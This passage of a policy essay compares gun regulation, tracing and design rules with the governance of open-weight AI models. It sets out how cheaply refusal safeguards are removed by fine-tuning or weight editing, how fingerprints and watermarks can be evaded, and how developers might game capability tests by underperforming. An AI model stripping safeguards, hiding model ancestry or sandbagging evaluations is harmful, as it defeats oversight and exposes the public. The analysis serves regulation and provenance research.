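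An exemption for one seller can matter more than it appears to. In 2023 O'Connor temporarily shielded another manufacturer, Blackhawk, from the rule. Until the Supreme Court lifted that protection, the company advertised itself as the last court-protected maker of such frames in the country and offered customers 10% off. The director of the Giffords organisation made a similar point about the new ruling, saying that by the judge's logic people barred from having guns could get untraceable ones without a background check.

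### The government's position

President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's gun regulations in February 2025, and gun-rights groups expected ATF to narrow this one. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) by Wisniewski, Brewer, Smid and colleagues, lawyers for both sides told the court on 2 April 2026 that ATF planned to amend the rule. About a week later, according to AmmoLand, the government told the challengers' lawyers that there would be no new rule. The government gave no public explanation, but AmmoLand's unnamed sources suggested that officials feared more legal and political trouble if they rewrote a rule whose core the Supreme Court had endorsed. The Justice Department later defended the rule before O'Connor.

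The department had 60 days from the final judgment of 18 August to appeal, and no report of an appeal has surfaced. Its record in other gun cases is mixed. In October ATF appealed against a decision on who counts as a gun dealer (Knighton, *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision*, 2026). But CBS News reports that Trump ordered the department not to appeal against a different ruling that loosened gun restrictions (*Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*, 2026).

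An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which has become less favourable to the government. On 19 November 2026, a divided panel of that court held in *United States v. Deare* that the Second Amendment's text covers selling guns as well as owning them. The defendant had been convicted of conspiring to deal in guns without a licence. The panel sent the case back to the trial court but didn't strike down the licensing law. If sellers can rely on the amendment directly, the government will have to find historical support for the duties it places on them, including those on kit companies.

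### Which part of a model to regulate

A model also has several components: the weights, the code that trains and runs it, and the training data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights matter most for governance because they are what a person needs to modify the model.

Like the frame of a gun, a model's weights are the one part that everyone who modifies the model needs. A law could therefore regulate weights without regulating the general-purpose software and computers that people use for fine-tuning.

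Developers already attach licence conditions to their weights, but these are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese military had used Meta's models, despite a licence that forbade it. They also found that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. A duty on all published weights would therefore treat a small experimental model like one of the most capable in the world. A law has to specify which weights it covers and what happens when somebody changes them.

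Regulators could treat every modified copy as a new model with its own responsible maker. That would create a great many makers, since most people who remove safeguards have published only one model each. Regulators could instead treat each copy as still belonging to the developer of the base model, who would then be responsible for strangers' modifications. European regulators chose an approach between these two.

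### The European one-third line

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of free and open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents.

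The Act doesn't specify when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission reasoned that this much further training would probably change the model's abilities or risks significantly. For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the change, so the modifier documents the added training and its data.

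Some developers don't disclose how much computing they used. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the figure should compare the computing used for the modification with one third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and with one third of 10^23 if it isn't.

The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and don't bind the courts. The Commission expected few modifiers to cross the threshold at first and reserved the right to change it. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's powers to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, so modifiers above the threshold now have more reason to care about it. Someone who removes safeguards has almost no reason to care, as the arithmetic shows.

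### How far below the line safeguard removal falls

Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Running the text through the model takes about two operations per parameter per token (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

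Training a base model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and one third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.

Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 500,000 tokens to remove its refusals. This is a generous estimate. Dombrowski and colleagues used 51 examples, which would come to about that many tokens if each ran to 500 tokens and the model went through the set 20 times. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^5) = 2.1 × 10^17 operations, one ten-millionth of the threshold.

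The table adds two cases. In one, a company teaches the model a new language with a billion tokens of text. In the other, someone runs 20,000 tokens of prompts through the model and then edits its weights directly. Direct editing involves no training, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six.

| Work on the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | Distance below the one-third line |
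|---|---|---|---|
| Further training that reaches the line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | None |
| Teaching it a new language | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 5,000 times |
| Removing refusals by fine-tuning | 500,000 | 2.1 × 10^17 | 10 million times |
| Removing refusals by direct editing | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 750 million times |

Lowering the threshold would not help. The harmless language project in this example uses 2,000 times as much computing as the fine-tuning that removes refusals, so any threshold low enough to cover the fine-tuning would also cover the language project. The European threshold identifies people who have in effect built a new model, as the Commission intended, but it is a poor measure of lost safeguards.

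Training compute is a better guide to which base models need attention, because training a model with more parameters on more text usually makes it more capable. But it can still mislead, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, which is less than half the total for the smaller model in the example and well below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

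### What American states have tried

California came close to making developers responsible for modified copies of their models. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before release, a developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties. Derivatives included both unmodified copies and copies that others had modified. The developer's safety plan would have had to consider what people might do to the model after training.

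Responsibility passed to the modifier only if they did substantial work. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A late amendment added the cost condition to reassure people who build on open models. Below these thresholds, the original developer still had to have taken reasonable care over foreseeable modifications.

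This resembled the approach to kits that Gorsuch later approved, because both depend partly on what a customer could easily turn a product into. It went further, though, because a developer under SB 1047 would have had to consider what every future user might do, while a kit seller's regulatory duties largely end after marking the frame and checking the buyer. Critics said this would discourage open release, since nobody can control a model after publishing it. Supporters could answer that the bill required reasonable care, not a guaranteed result.

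Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

SB 53, which California passed the next year, mostly requires transparency from developers. All of them must publish information about new models and report serious incidents, and the largest must also publish safety frameworks. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train a model. A person who downloads a finished model and modifies it using 10^17 operations does not qualify, even if the original was well above the threshold.

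New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't cover such people either. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the act requires large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The version that legislators first passed in June 2025 did cover one type of derivative, a model made by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an existing one), but only if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

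Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, but again only for large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask whether a developer had tested its model with the safeguards removed, but a hobbyist who removes them does not have to file anything.

All three state laws therefore regulate the equivalent of the gun factory. Training the model in the worked example took about one-sixteenth of the computing set by California's threshold, so it would not by itself make the model's developer a frontier developer there.

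### A threshold based on function

One response to Newsom's complaint would be to define a regulated model by what it can do. Such a law might cover any open-weight model that a user could readily modify to give serious help with a biological weapon, for example. ATF's eight factors apply well to safeguard removal.

| ATF's factor | Removing a model's safeguards |
|---|---|
| Time | Under ten minutes for Llama 3.3 in the Financial Times's test |
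| Ease | A free tool automates the work |
| Expertise | Little now; until late 2025, a working knowledge of the model's internals |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer for many models; rented hardware for the largest |
| Parts availability | The weights and the tool are free to download |
| Expense | Under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model with 2024 technology |
| Scope | A small change to behaviour that leaves most knowledge intact |
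| Feasibility | Little damage from direct editing, except in some of the largest models |

By these answers, nearly every open-weight model is readily convertible, so the word "readily" would do little to distinguish them. Unlike unfinished frames, which differ mainly in how much work remains, models differ more in their capabilities. A useful threshold would therefore have to be based on the dangerous capabilities a model has after someone removes its safeguards.

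Vagueness is a harder problem here than it is with guns. A court can ask whether a finished gun fires, but help with a weapon is a matter of degree, and experts disagree about how much a given answer adds to what is already in a library. A law that covered models capable of "serious help" and left an agency to work out the details would give a judge like O'Connor more to object to than ATF's rule did.

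Legislators could replace the adjective with a procedure. A tester might have 24 hours and $1,000 of computing to remove a model's safeguards by listed methods, and would then run the modified model on a published set of tasks. The law would cover the original model if the modified version scored above a fixed mark. A developer could run the same procedure before release to find out whether the law covers its model, which answers most of O'Connor's objection about notice.

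The history of ATF's rule suggests caution about such precision. Under the old one-hour test and the guidance that followed it, manufacturers designed products to fall just outside the definition. The eight open-ended factors made that harder, but O'Connor found them too vague. A model developer could similarly get around a precise test by training a model to do badly on the published tasks while keeping closely related skills. The tasks and removal methods would also go out of date within months. Secret tasks would be harder to game, but developers would again be unsure how the rule applied to their models unless the regulator gave them a binding answer before release. There is a precedent for this, since ATF has long classified gun products on request.

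Vagueness may be less of a legal obstacle for rules on models than for rules on guns. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rule for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It said courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can study the law and ask officials what it means, and in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties. Courts apply a stricter test when a law threatens a constitutional right. Model developers are few, well advised and already testing their own products. Their best counterargument would be that publishing weights is speech, which could trigger the stricter test.

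The same law would work badly for the people who modify models. Most cannot test for dangerous biology knowledge, and some weaken a model's refusals by accident. A functional threshold therefore makes more sense as a duty that the base model's developer must meet before release. It also avoids the loophole that California and Giffords complained about. A rule that covered only releases bundled with removal tools would miss almost all of them, since users can get the tools elsewhere, just as gun owners can buy a jig from another shop.

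## Serial numbers and tracing, for guns and for models

The 2022 rule required kit sellers to put serial numbers on parts that had none. A serial number helps solve crimes only if records connect it to a person. A similar system for AI models would need a mark that survives modification, as well as records that connect the mark to a person.

### How a trace runs

Police who recover a gun can send its markings to ATF's National Tracing Center, the only such facility in the country. The centre may trace guns only for law enforcement agencies investigating crimes. Its staff follow the serial number from the manufacturer or importer to the dealer whose records name the first buyer. Many large manufacturers and wholesalers let the centre search their electronic records directly, and dealers who close must send it their records within 30 days. ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025) reports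 nearly 640,000 trace requests in the 2024 fiscal year.

A trace can identify a suspect quickly. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his gun behind. The trace gave police the name of a buyer they had never heard of, and they arrested him within hours. ATF (2026) estimates that about 75% of trace requests produce a useful lead. It published that figure while members of Congress were questioning its records, and it doesn't say how many leads led to an arrest.

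A trace normally ends at the first retail buyer, who is often not the offender. Federal law doesn't require private owners to record a resale. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in 2024, a trace led agents to the person who had bought the rifle, and they needed other intelligence to identify the gunman. In a 2016 survey of prisoners who had a gun during their offence, only 7% said they had bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name, while 43% had got it on the illicit market and 25% from family or friends.

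California's records go further because the state requires nearly all transfers, including private sales, to go through dealers. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, used these records to follow guns past the first buyer. The median time to recovery was 14.9 years from the first sale and 12.8 years from the last recorded sale, so the extra records brought investigators about two years closer to the crime. But only 28% of the handguns police recovered in 2021 had any California sale on record, down from about 40% in 2019. More guns were coming from other states, and more were home-made.

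A criminal can grind off a serial number, but laboratories can sometimes restore it because stamping also deforms the metal underneath. A ghost gun has no serial number to restore. Police still report these guns through the tracing system, but ATF explains that a "trace" of a privately made firearm means only that the agency has logged the recovery.

### Asking home builders to apply for a number

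Some states try to fill this gap by making builders number their own guns. Since 2019 California has required anyone with a privately made firearm to get a serial number from the state's justice department. The department checks that the applicant may legally have a gun, then issues a number for the owner to put on the home-made gun. By ATF's count, at least 17 states and the District of Columbia regulate home-made guns, though not all require serial numbers.

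When a builder complies, the serial number leads directly to the person who made the gun, with no need to trace it through manufacturers and dealers. But someone planning a crime has good reason not to apply for a number, and the state would reject anyone barred from having guns. The Constitution can also limit enforcement. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a felon for having an unregistered sawn-off shotgun, because registering it would have meant incriminating himself. Congress later rewrote that law, but the same problem remains for any scheme that asks people to report their own illegal guns.

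These laws therefore mainly affect careful hobbyists. They help police trace a hobbyist's gun if it is later stolen or sold, and they give police grounds to charge someone found with an unmarked one. Laqueur and colleagues suspect that such enforcement accounts for some of the growth in California's ghost-gun recoveries. Having the kit seller number the frame is more dependable, because the frame is already marked when the buyer receives it.

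### What gun owners report

*Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026), the first nationally representative survey of home-made guns, suggests that about half have a serial number. The polling company Ipsos invited 21,907 members of a panel of American adults to take the survey online in December 2024, and about 59% completed it. Of the 4,059 respondents who owned a working gun, 138 had at least one that was privately made.

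From those 138 people, the researchers estimate that 2.9 million adults own about 10.1 million privately made firearms, 4.9 million of them without serial numbers. About a third of the guns came from kits, another third came from unfinished frames or receivers, and 16% were 3D-printed. The total is uncertain because it depends on an average of 3.5 guns per owner, with a margin of error from 1.8 to 5.2, which alone would put the total between about 5 million and 15 million. The average also excludes one respondent who reported 100 such guns. Including that person raises the estimate to 12.8 million.

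The survey also asked owners about the home-made gun they had acquired most recently.

| Most recent home-made gun | Acquired in the past 24 months (40 owners) | Acquired earlier (91 owners) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a serial number | 68.9% | 53.8% | 0.14 |
| Owner had a background check | 67.2% | 45.2% | 0.046 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. The difference in background checks just meets the usual standard of 0.05, but the difference in serial numbers does not.

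Fletcher and colleagues say their sample was too small to test whether the 2022 rule caused the two increases, although the 24 months began soon after it took effect. They also didn't ask whether the guns came from licensed dealers, and they can't separate the kits that the rule covers from the printed guns that it mostly doesn't. States were changing their own laws over the same period. The survey question covered any gun "put together from parts", which could include a rifle built around a factory receiver that already had a number. A shift toward such rifles could raise the share of guns with serial numbers even if no seller changed its practice.

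People with illegal guns are the least likely to mention them in a survey, so the figures describe hobbyists better than criminals. Even among the recent guns, nearly a third had no serial number.

### Marks left by a printer

A printed frame without a serial number may still carry traces of the machine that made it. Small flaws in a printer's nozzle, belts and motors leave a repeatable texture in the plastic. In 2018 researchers at the University at Buffalo tested PrinTracker, a system that identifies printers by using an ordinary scanner to capture this texture. It matched keys to the right one of 14 printers 99.8% of the time. A team at the University of Illinois later used photographs to match parts to 21 machines with 98% accuracy.

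Both experiments tested whether a part could be matched to one printer in a known group. A detective with a frame from a crime scene has no such group to choose from, because nobody keeps a national file of printers' marks. Replacing the nozzle may also change the marks. The method is more promising once police have seized a suspect's printer, because they can print a sample and compare it with the frame, much as examiners compare a bullet with test shots from a gun. Even with a match, they would still have to prove who was using the printer.

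### Records of a model's descent

The simplest counterpart of a serial number for a model is a record of its parent, the model it was made from. Hugging Face gives uploaders an optional field for this but doesn't verify what they enter. No parent is listed for more than 60% of its models, according to research cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing models. Many people who remove safeguards do advertise the base model, because they want users to find their work, but someone who sells a modified model as their own invention has good reason to leave the field blank.

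A registry of base models would depend less on uploaders' honesty. The few organisations that train leading models could each file a fingerprint before release, which is a compact set of measurements that identifies a model and its descendants. Hosts could then compare every upload with the registered fingerprints, whatever the uploader had written about it.

### Fingerprints in the weights

Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes them only a little. Comparing two models weight by weight therefore gives a similarity score near 1 for a parent and its child and near 0 for unrelated models. For example, the modelDNA tool gave a compressed copy of a model from the company Mistral a score of 0.998 against the original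 and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

The largest of these tests, in *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared eight fingerprinting methods on 149 models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the two methods that used the weights directly identified 94% and 99% of true descendants. The four methods that used only a model's answers identified between 23% and 36%.

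The weight-based methods still worked well after common changes such as fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) and quantization (compressing a model by storing each weight less precisely). But in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), the weight-by-weight comparison showed almost no similarity after pruning, which deletes some of the weights. A newer method, from Thakur and Khoury's *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), still recognised pruned models in tests on small networks and GPT-2, an early language model.

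A merged model combines several parent models, and fingerprints can sometimes show how much of each went into it. The maker of Monarch-7B published the proportions of its three parents as 36%, 34% and 30%. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29% from the weights alone. But the tool needs a list of possible parents, and it labelled even this close estimate ambiguous because two of the parents were so alike.

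A model whose safeguards have been removed should be easy to trace to its base model, because the removal changes the weights so little. But the tool misclassified one lightly fine-tuned model as a compressed copy of its parent, because its measurements of the two were almost the same. A host could learn that an upload descends from Llama and still not know whether its safeguards were intact. To find out, the host would have to give the model harmful requests and see whether it refused.

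People can hide a model's ancestry in several ways. Rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers defeats direct comparison, though some fingerprints are designed to withstand this. Adding layers can also work, as modelDNA found no match for a model that its makers had extended from 32 layers to 48. Distilling the model into a new one leaves no shared weights to find. These methods take more skill than using the automated removal tool, so fingerprints would probably catch casual uploaders more often than determined ones.

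A registry needs to compare each model on Hugging Face only with a short list of base models, since comparing every model with every other would be impractical. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool has 37 base models on its list and takes about two minutes per model it checks. At that speed, one computer would need 11 years to check the site's 2.9 million entries, and a hundred computers would need about six weeks. Some entries are in formats the tool can't read.

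False matches matter more when a match has serious consequences. In July 2025 an anonymous group published evidence that a model from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, was derived from one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied it, and the dispute continued in the press, with no neutral body to repeat the analysis. Tracing also requires establishing which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out that most similarity scores are the same in both directions, and proposes using a third model from the same family to tell parent from child. A regulator that penalised people based on a fingerprint would need agreed thresholds and an independent laboratory.

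### Identifying a model from its answers

Investigators often can't access the weights. A criminal service may run a modified model on its own server and show customers only the answers. The ordinary methods of matching answers did badly in Shao and colleagues' test.

A stronger method uses the order of the training data. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than old ones, so a developer can check whether a suspect model better predicts examples from later in the developer's own training run. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested this method on more than 40 fine-tuned models. In all but six cases, the odds of seeing such a pattern in an unrelated model were at most about one in 100 million. The test needs the original training order, which most developers don't publish, so an outside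 investigator would need the developer's help.

Tracing is harder still when police have only a piece of text. One version of the test needed several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a fraudulent email contains. Another worked with a few hundred, but the developer first had to repeat the last part of training several times with the examples in a different order. That would be very expensive for a large model, and the researchers ran most of these experiments on tiny models.

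Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to respond to certain prompts in a distinctive way. In *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning completely erased one earlier fingerprint of this type, and merging quickly erased two. The paper's new fingerprint stayed detectable nearly 100% of the time after merging. An investigator could check an online service for such a fingerprint by sending it the prompts, but could not check an email this way.

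### Watermarks in the weights

A watermark is meant to mark the text itself. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the model picks green ones slightly more often than chance. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green words. Companies that run closed models can add the watermark as the model writes. On a downloaded model, the user controls that step and can turn it off, so the developer has to train the preference for green words into the weights.

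Later changes to the weights weaken a model's tendency to watermark its text. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that fine-tuning a watermarked model cut the detection rate from about 98% to between 15% and 40%. The table also includes results from *MarkTune* (2025) and *OpenMarkX* (2025). All three studies allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary text, but they used different watermarks and test settings, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

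| Test | Before changes | After compression | After merging | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MarkTune* | 96% | 75% | 58% | Not shown here |
| *OpenMarkX* | Not shown here | Not shown here | 28% | 43% after 300 steps, 17% after 1,500 |
| Scharff and colleagues | About 98% | Not shown here | Varies with the recipe | 15–40% |

None of this damage requires bad intent. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned their models on German and mathematics, and a company doing the same could remove most of the watermark without knowing it was there. Merging is also common, and Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. The researchers' remedy is to simulate merging while training the watermark, which raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points.

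Even a much better watermark would be hard to use for screening. Suppose an email company checks a million messages, of which 1,000 come from a watermarked model that someone has since fine-tuned. If the detector catches 20% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will find 200 real cases and raise 9,990 false alarms. A criminal can also rewrite the text or switch to a model that never had a watermark.

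### From the model to the person

A gun's serial number identifies a single gun, which the dealer's record connects to a buyer, whereas every copy of a model has the same fingerprint. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face in early 2026. Proving that a piece of malware came from that model would therefore tell police little about who made it.

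To trace a user, a host would have to put a different mark in each copy of a model and record who downloaded it. Two users could average their copies to make the marks harder to read. If someone passed a copy on, the trace would end at the first recipient, as it does with a resold gun, and that person might have done nothing wrong. Copies downloaded before the scheme began would have no mark.

Such a scheme would also create a list of everyone who downloads a model, and American gun politics suggests how people would react. Mone (2023) notes in *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system* that Congress banned a federal gun registry in 1986, and Parsons counts four provisions against such a registry. Gun-rights groups still fear that ATF's files could become one. Vespa (2026), in *GOP Congressman Wants to Know Why the ATF Essentially Has a Gun*, reports that a Republican congressman objected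 to the agency's 1.4 billion records. Only the law stops ATF from searching them by name, and a later Congress could change that law.

Weaker records have a drawback too. Parsons estimates that ATF's proposed change to its record-keeping rules could hinder about 50,000 traces a year, roughly 8% of the total. Her figure comes from a gun-control group, but it shows that old sales records are still in regular use.

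Fingerprinting base models raises fewer privacy concerns, because a host can compute the fingerprint from files the uploader has already made public, without knowing who downloaded them. Lawful users would also have little to do, since the host would make the comparison. Someone adapting a model to Welsh, for example, would not have to apply for anything. Watermarks affect lawful users more, because they could reveal that a person had used AI to write something private.

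Model fingerprints would be most useful for revealing patterns across many models. Gun traces can be used this way too. ATF describes an Atlanta investigation that traced about 116 guns and led to charges against nine people in a smuggling case. Fingerprints could show which base models people most often strip of safeguards, and help a host find renamed copies of a model it has removed. They could also help developers warn people about inherited faults. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that prompts designed to trick a parent model work better on its descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models.

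Developers have so far shown little public interest in provenance methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025 and found no mention of such methods as a safety measure.

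## Building limits into the product: pistols, printers and models

Tracing starts after somebody has done harm. Several states have recently tried to act earlier by requiring the makers of pistols and 3D printers to build products that are harder to misuse. AI developers have no comparable duty, but researchers are working on models that resist modification, and the best results have improved over the past two years.

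### Pistols that are easy to convert

A semi-automatic pistol fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. With a conversion device, it fires continuously at up to 1,200 rounds a minute, according to the City of Seattle's *Glock Complaint* (2025). Federal law already treats a converted pistol as a machine gun and bars almost all civilians from having one. Yet the devices sell for as little as $10, according to Giffords Law Center's *State of Minnesota v. Glock, Inc., & Glock Ges.m.b.H*. *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co* (O'Neal, 2026) reports that detectives in one Minnesota county had just seized nearly 1,000 of them.

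People call the devices "Glock switches" because they are most often found on pistols made by Glock, an Austrian company with an American subsidiary. In its complaint against the company, Baltimore contrasts Glock's pistols with similar ones from Smith & Wesson, SIG Sauer and other makers. If the contrast is accurate, a pistol of this type can be made harder to convert and still sell.

California's AB 1127, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, puts pressure on pistol design by restricting what dealers may sell. Since 1 July 2026, licensed dealers may not sell a "machinegun-convertible pistol", according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. The definition depends on one internal part and on whether a person could convert the pistol by hand or with household tools. Dealers face escalating penalties, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025).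 The law also extends gun companies' existing duty to use "reasonable controls", which now include steps to prevent people from fitting converters to the companies' guns, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025).

A manufacturer can return a pistol to sale by redesigning it. Legislators made this easier by changing the state's roster, the list of handguns that dealers may sell. Pistols already on the roster at the start of 2026 can, on certain conditions, be tested without two safety features that the state otherwise requires. Without that exception, an older safety rule might have kept the safer version off the market.

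Supporters call the law narrow. Moms Demand Action's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California* points out that it exempts sales to police and gave dealers time to sell their existing stock. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *California’s AB 1127* calls it a backdoor ban on many striker-fired pistols, a common modern type, and objects to outlawing their sale because somebody might modify them illegally. Critics could raise much the same objection to a rule that restricted an open-weight model because of what a stranger might do to it.

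Targeting one company's design makes sense if that company's guns are common at crime scenes. Glock made 8,548 (18.5%) of the guns that California police recovered in 2025, according to the Smoking Gun's *California's Crime Gun Report Points to Glock and Turner's Outdoorsman* (2026). Nearly 21% of the recovered Glocks with a known sale date had been sold less than a year before recovery, compared with 9.5% for Smith & Wesson. But Glock also sells many pistols, and these figures don't show how many of the recovered Glocks had a conversion device.

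### Old stock in court

AB 1127 exempts existing pistols. Dealers may sell stock they received before 2026, and private owners may sell to each other through a dealer. Such exemptions have had opposite effects in two courts.

The US Justice Department sued California on the day the ban began, and its suit also challenges the roster (*DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns*, 2026). Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to suspend the law during the case. She wrote that the claim might have merit, but she doubted that the department could bring it under a statute about patterns of misconduct by law enforcement officers. She also thought the exceptions weakened the case for urgent action, since Californians could still get these pistols in several ways (Edwards, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, 2026).

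A similar exemption helped the challengers in Connecticut. On 30 September 2026, the day before the state's ban was due to apply to newly made pistols, Judge Kari Dooley temporarily blocked it, as Dwyer (2026) reported in *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*. According to Hutchison (2026), in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*, she saw no adequate explanation of why a pistol made that day needed no regulation while an identical one made 24 hours later did. A September ruling kept Maryland's ban in effect, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*, and Glock has since brought its own suit, which Knighton (2026) covers in *Glock Sues Maryland Over Gun Ban*.

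The rulings in California and Connecticut are preliminary. Still, Dooley's question is awkward for any design rule that applies only to new products. A rule for AI models would have to be limited in this way, since nobody can redesign a model that people have already downloaded. A legislature would do well to record its reasons for covering only new products, for example that such a rule gradually reduces the share of products in circulation that are dangerous, or that manufacturers need time to adapt.

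### The suits against Glock

Cities and states have also asked courts to order a redesign. Minnesota and New Jersey sued Glock in December 2024 (JURIST, *Minnesota and New Jersey sue Glock for selling handguns*, 2024). Both want to stop sales of easily convertible pistols, and Minnesota also wants the court to order Glock to change the design. Chicago, Baltimore and Seattle have also sued, and Delaware did so in October 2026 (Reynolds, *Jennings sues Glock gun manufacturer in first-of-its-kind automatic weapons case*, 2026).

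The plaintiffs allege that Glock has known for years how easily people convert its pistols and has kept selling them, not that it makes or sells the switches. Minnesota also alleges that the company promoted automatic fire on its website and social media. In response, Glock claims protection under the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a federal statute that shields gun companies from most suits over crimes committed with their products.

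So far judges have mostly let the cases proceed. In Chicago, Judge Allen Walker held that the city's claims fell under an exception to the statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *Glock Inc. Must Face Chicago Lawsuit Over Pistol ‘Switches’* (2025). In January 2026 he denied requests for an early appeal, and in his *Order Denying Defendants Rule 308 Motions* (Walker, 2026) he described one defendant's questions as factual ones that an appeal court could not yet settle. He refused Glock an early appeal again that spring, even though the Illinois Supreme Court had ordered one in a similar case against Smith & Wesson (Beecher Local's *Glock can’t appeal judge’s greenlighting of Chicago’s ‘switches’ suit* (2026)).

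In March 2026, a Baltimore judge allowed the city's joint case with Maryland against Glock to go ahead. *In Major Victory for Public Safety* (2026), published by Everytown Law, which represents the plaintiffs, counts this as the fifth time a court had refused to dismiss a suit of this kind against the company. The rulings mean only that the claims are good enough to investigate, and no judge in these five cases had yet decided that the design was unlawful.

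### Whether the redesign worked

Glock began replacing much of its range with redesigned models in late 2025, when AB 1127 had just become law and several suits were under way. The timing suggests that the legal pressure had some effect. It is disputed whether the redesign made conversion harder.

Minnesota, which is suing Glock, told the court that the company's new designs "fail to prevent quick and easy conversion", according to FOX 9's *Despite new Glock models, Minnesota charges ahead with lawsuit against gunmaker*. The state added the new models to its complaint in April 2026. This is an allegation, and the state's case would be weaker if the redesign worked. No independent test of the new pistols has surfaced to confirm or refute the claim.

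The dispute also shows two ways to write such a law. AB 1127 names a part, so a manufacturer can tell exactly what to change. But people who make conversion devices can redesign them too, and the pistol may then comply with the law and still be just as easy to convert. Maryland's bill, as introduced, depended instead on whether a person could "readily" convert the pistol. That test matches the danger more closely, but it has the vagueness that troubled Judge O'Connor in the case about unfinished frames.

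Even a perfect redesign would leave millions of older Glocks in circulation. It also would not affect the many home-made pistols that copy the older design.

### What a printer would have to recognise

Until 2026, laws on home-made guns applied to the people who made or sold them. New laws in New York and California require 3D printers to block certain print jobs. Governor Hochul signed New York's law in May 2026, and California's AB 2047 followed in the autumn.

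ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) describes blocking software that would compare each design with a digital library of gun parts before printing and reject it if it was too similar to one of them. One method analyses the object's shape, dimensions and structure, so that renaming the file or rotating the design makes no difference. An engineer at Dartmouth College likens it to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photograph.

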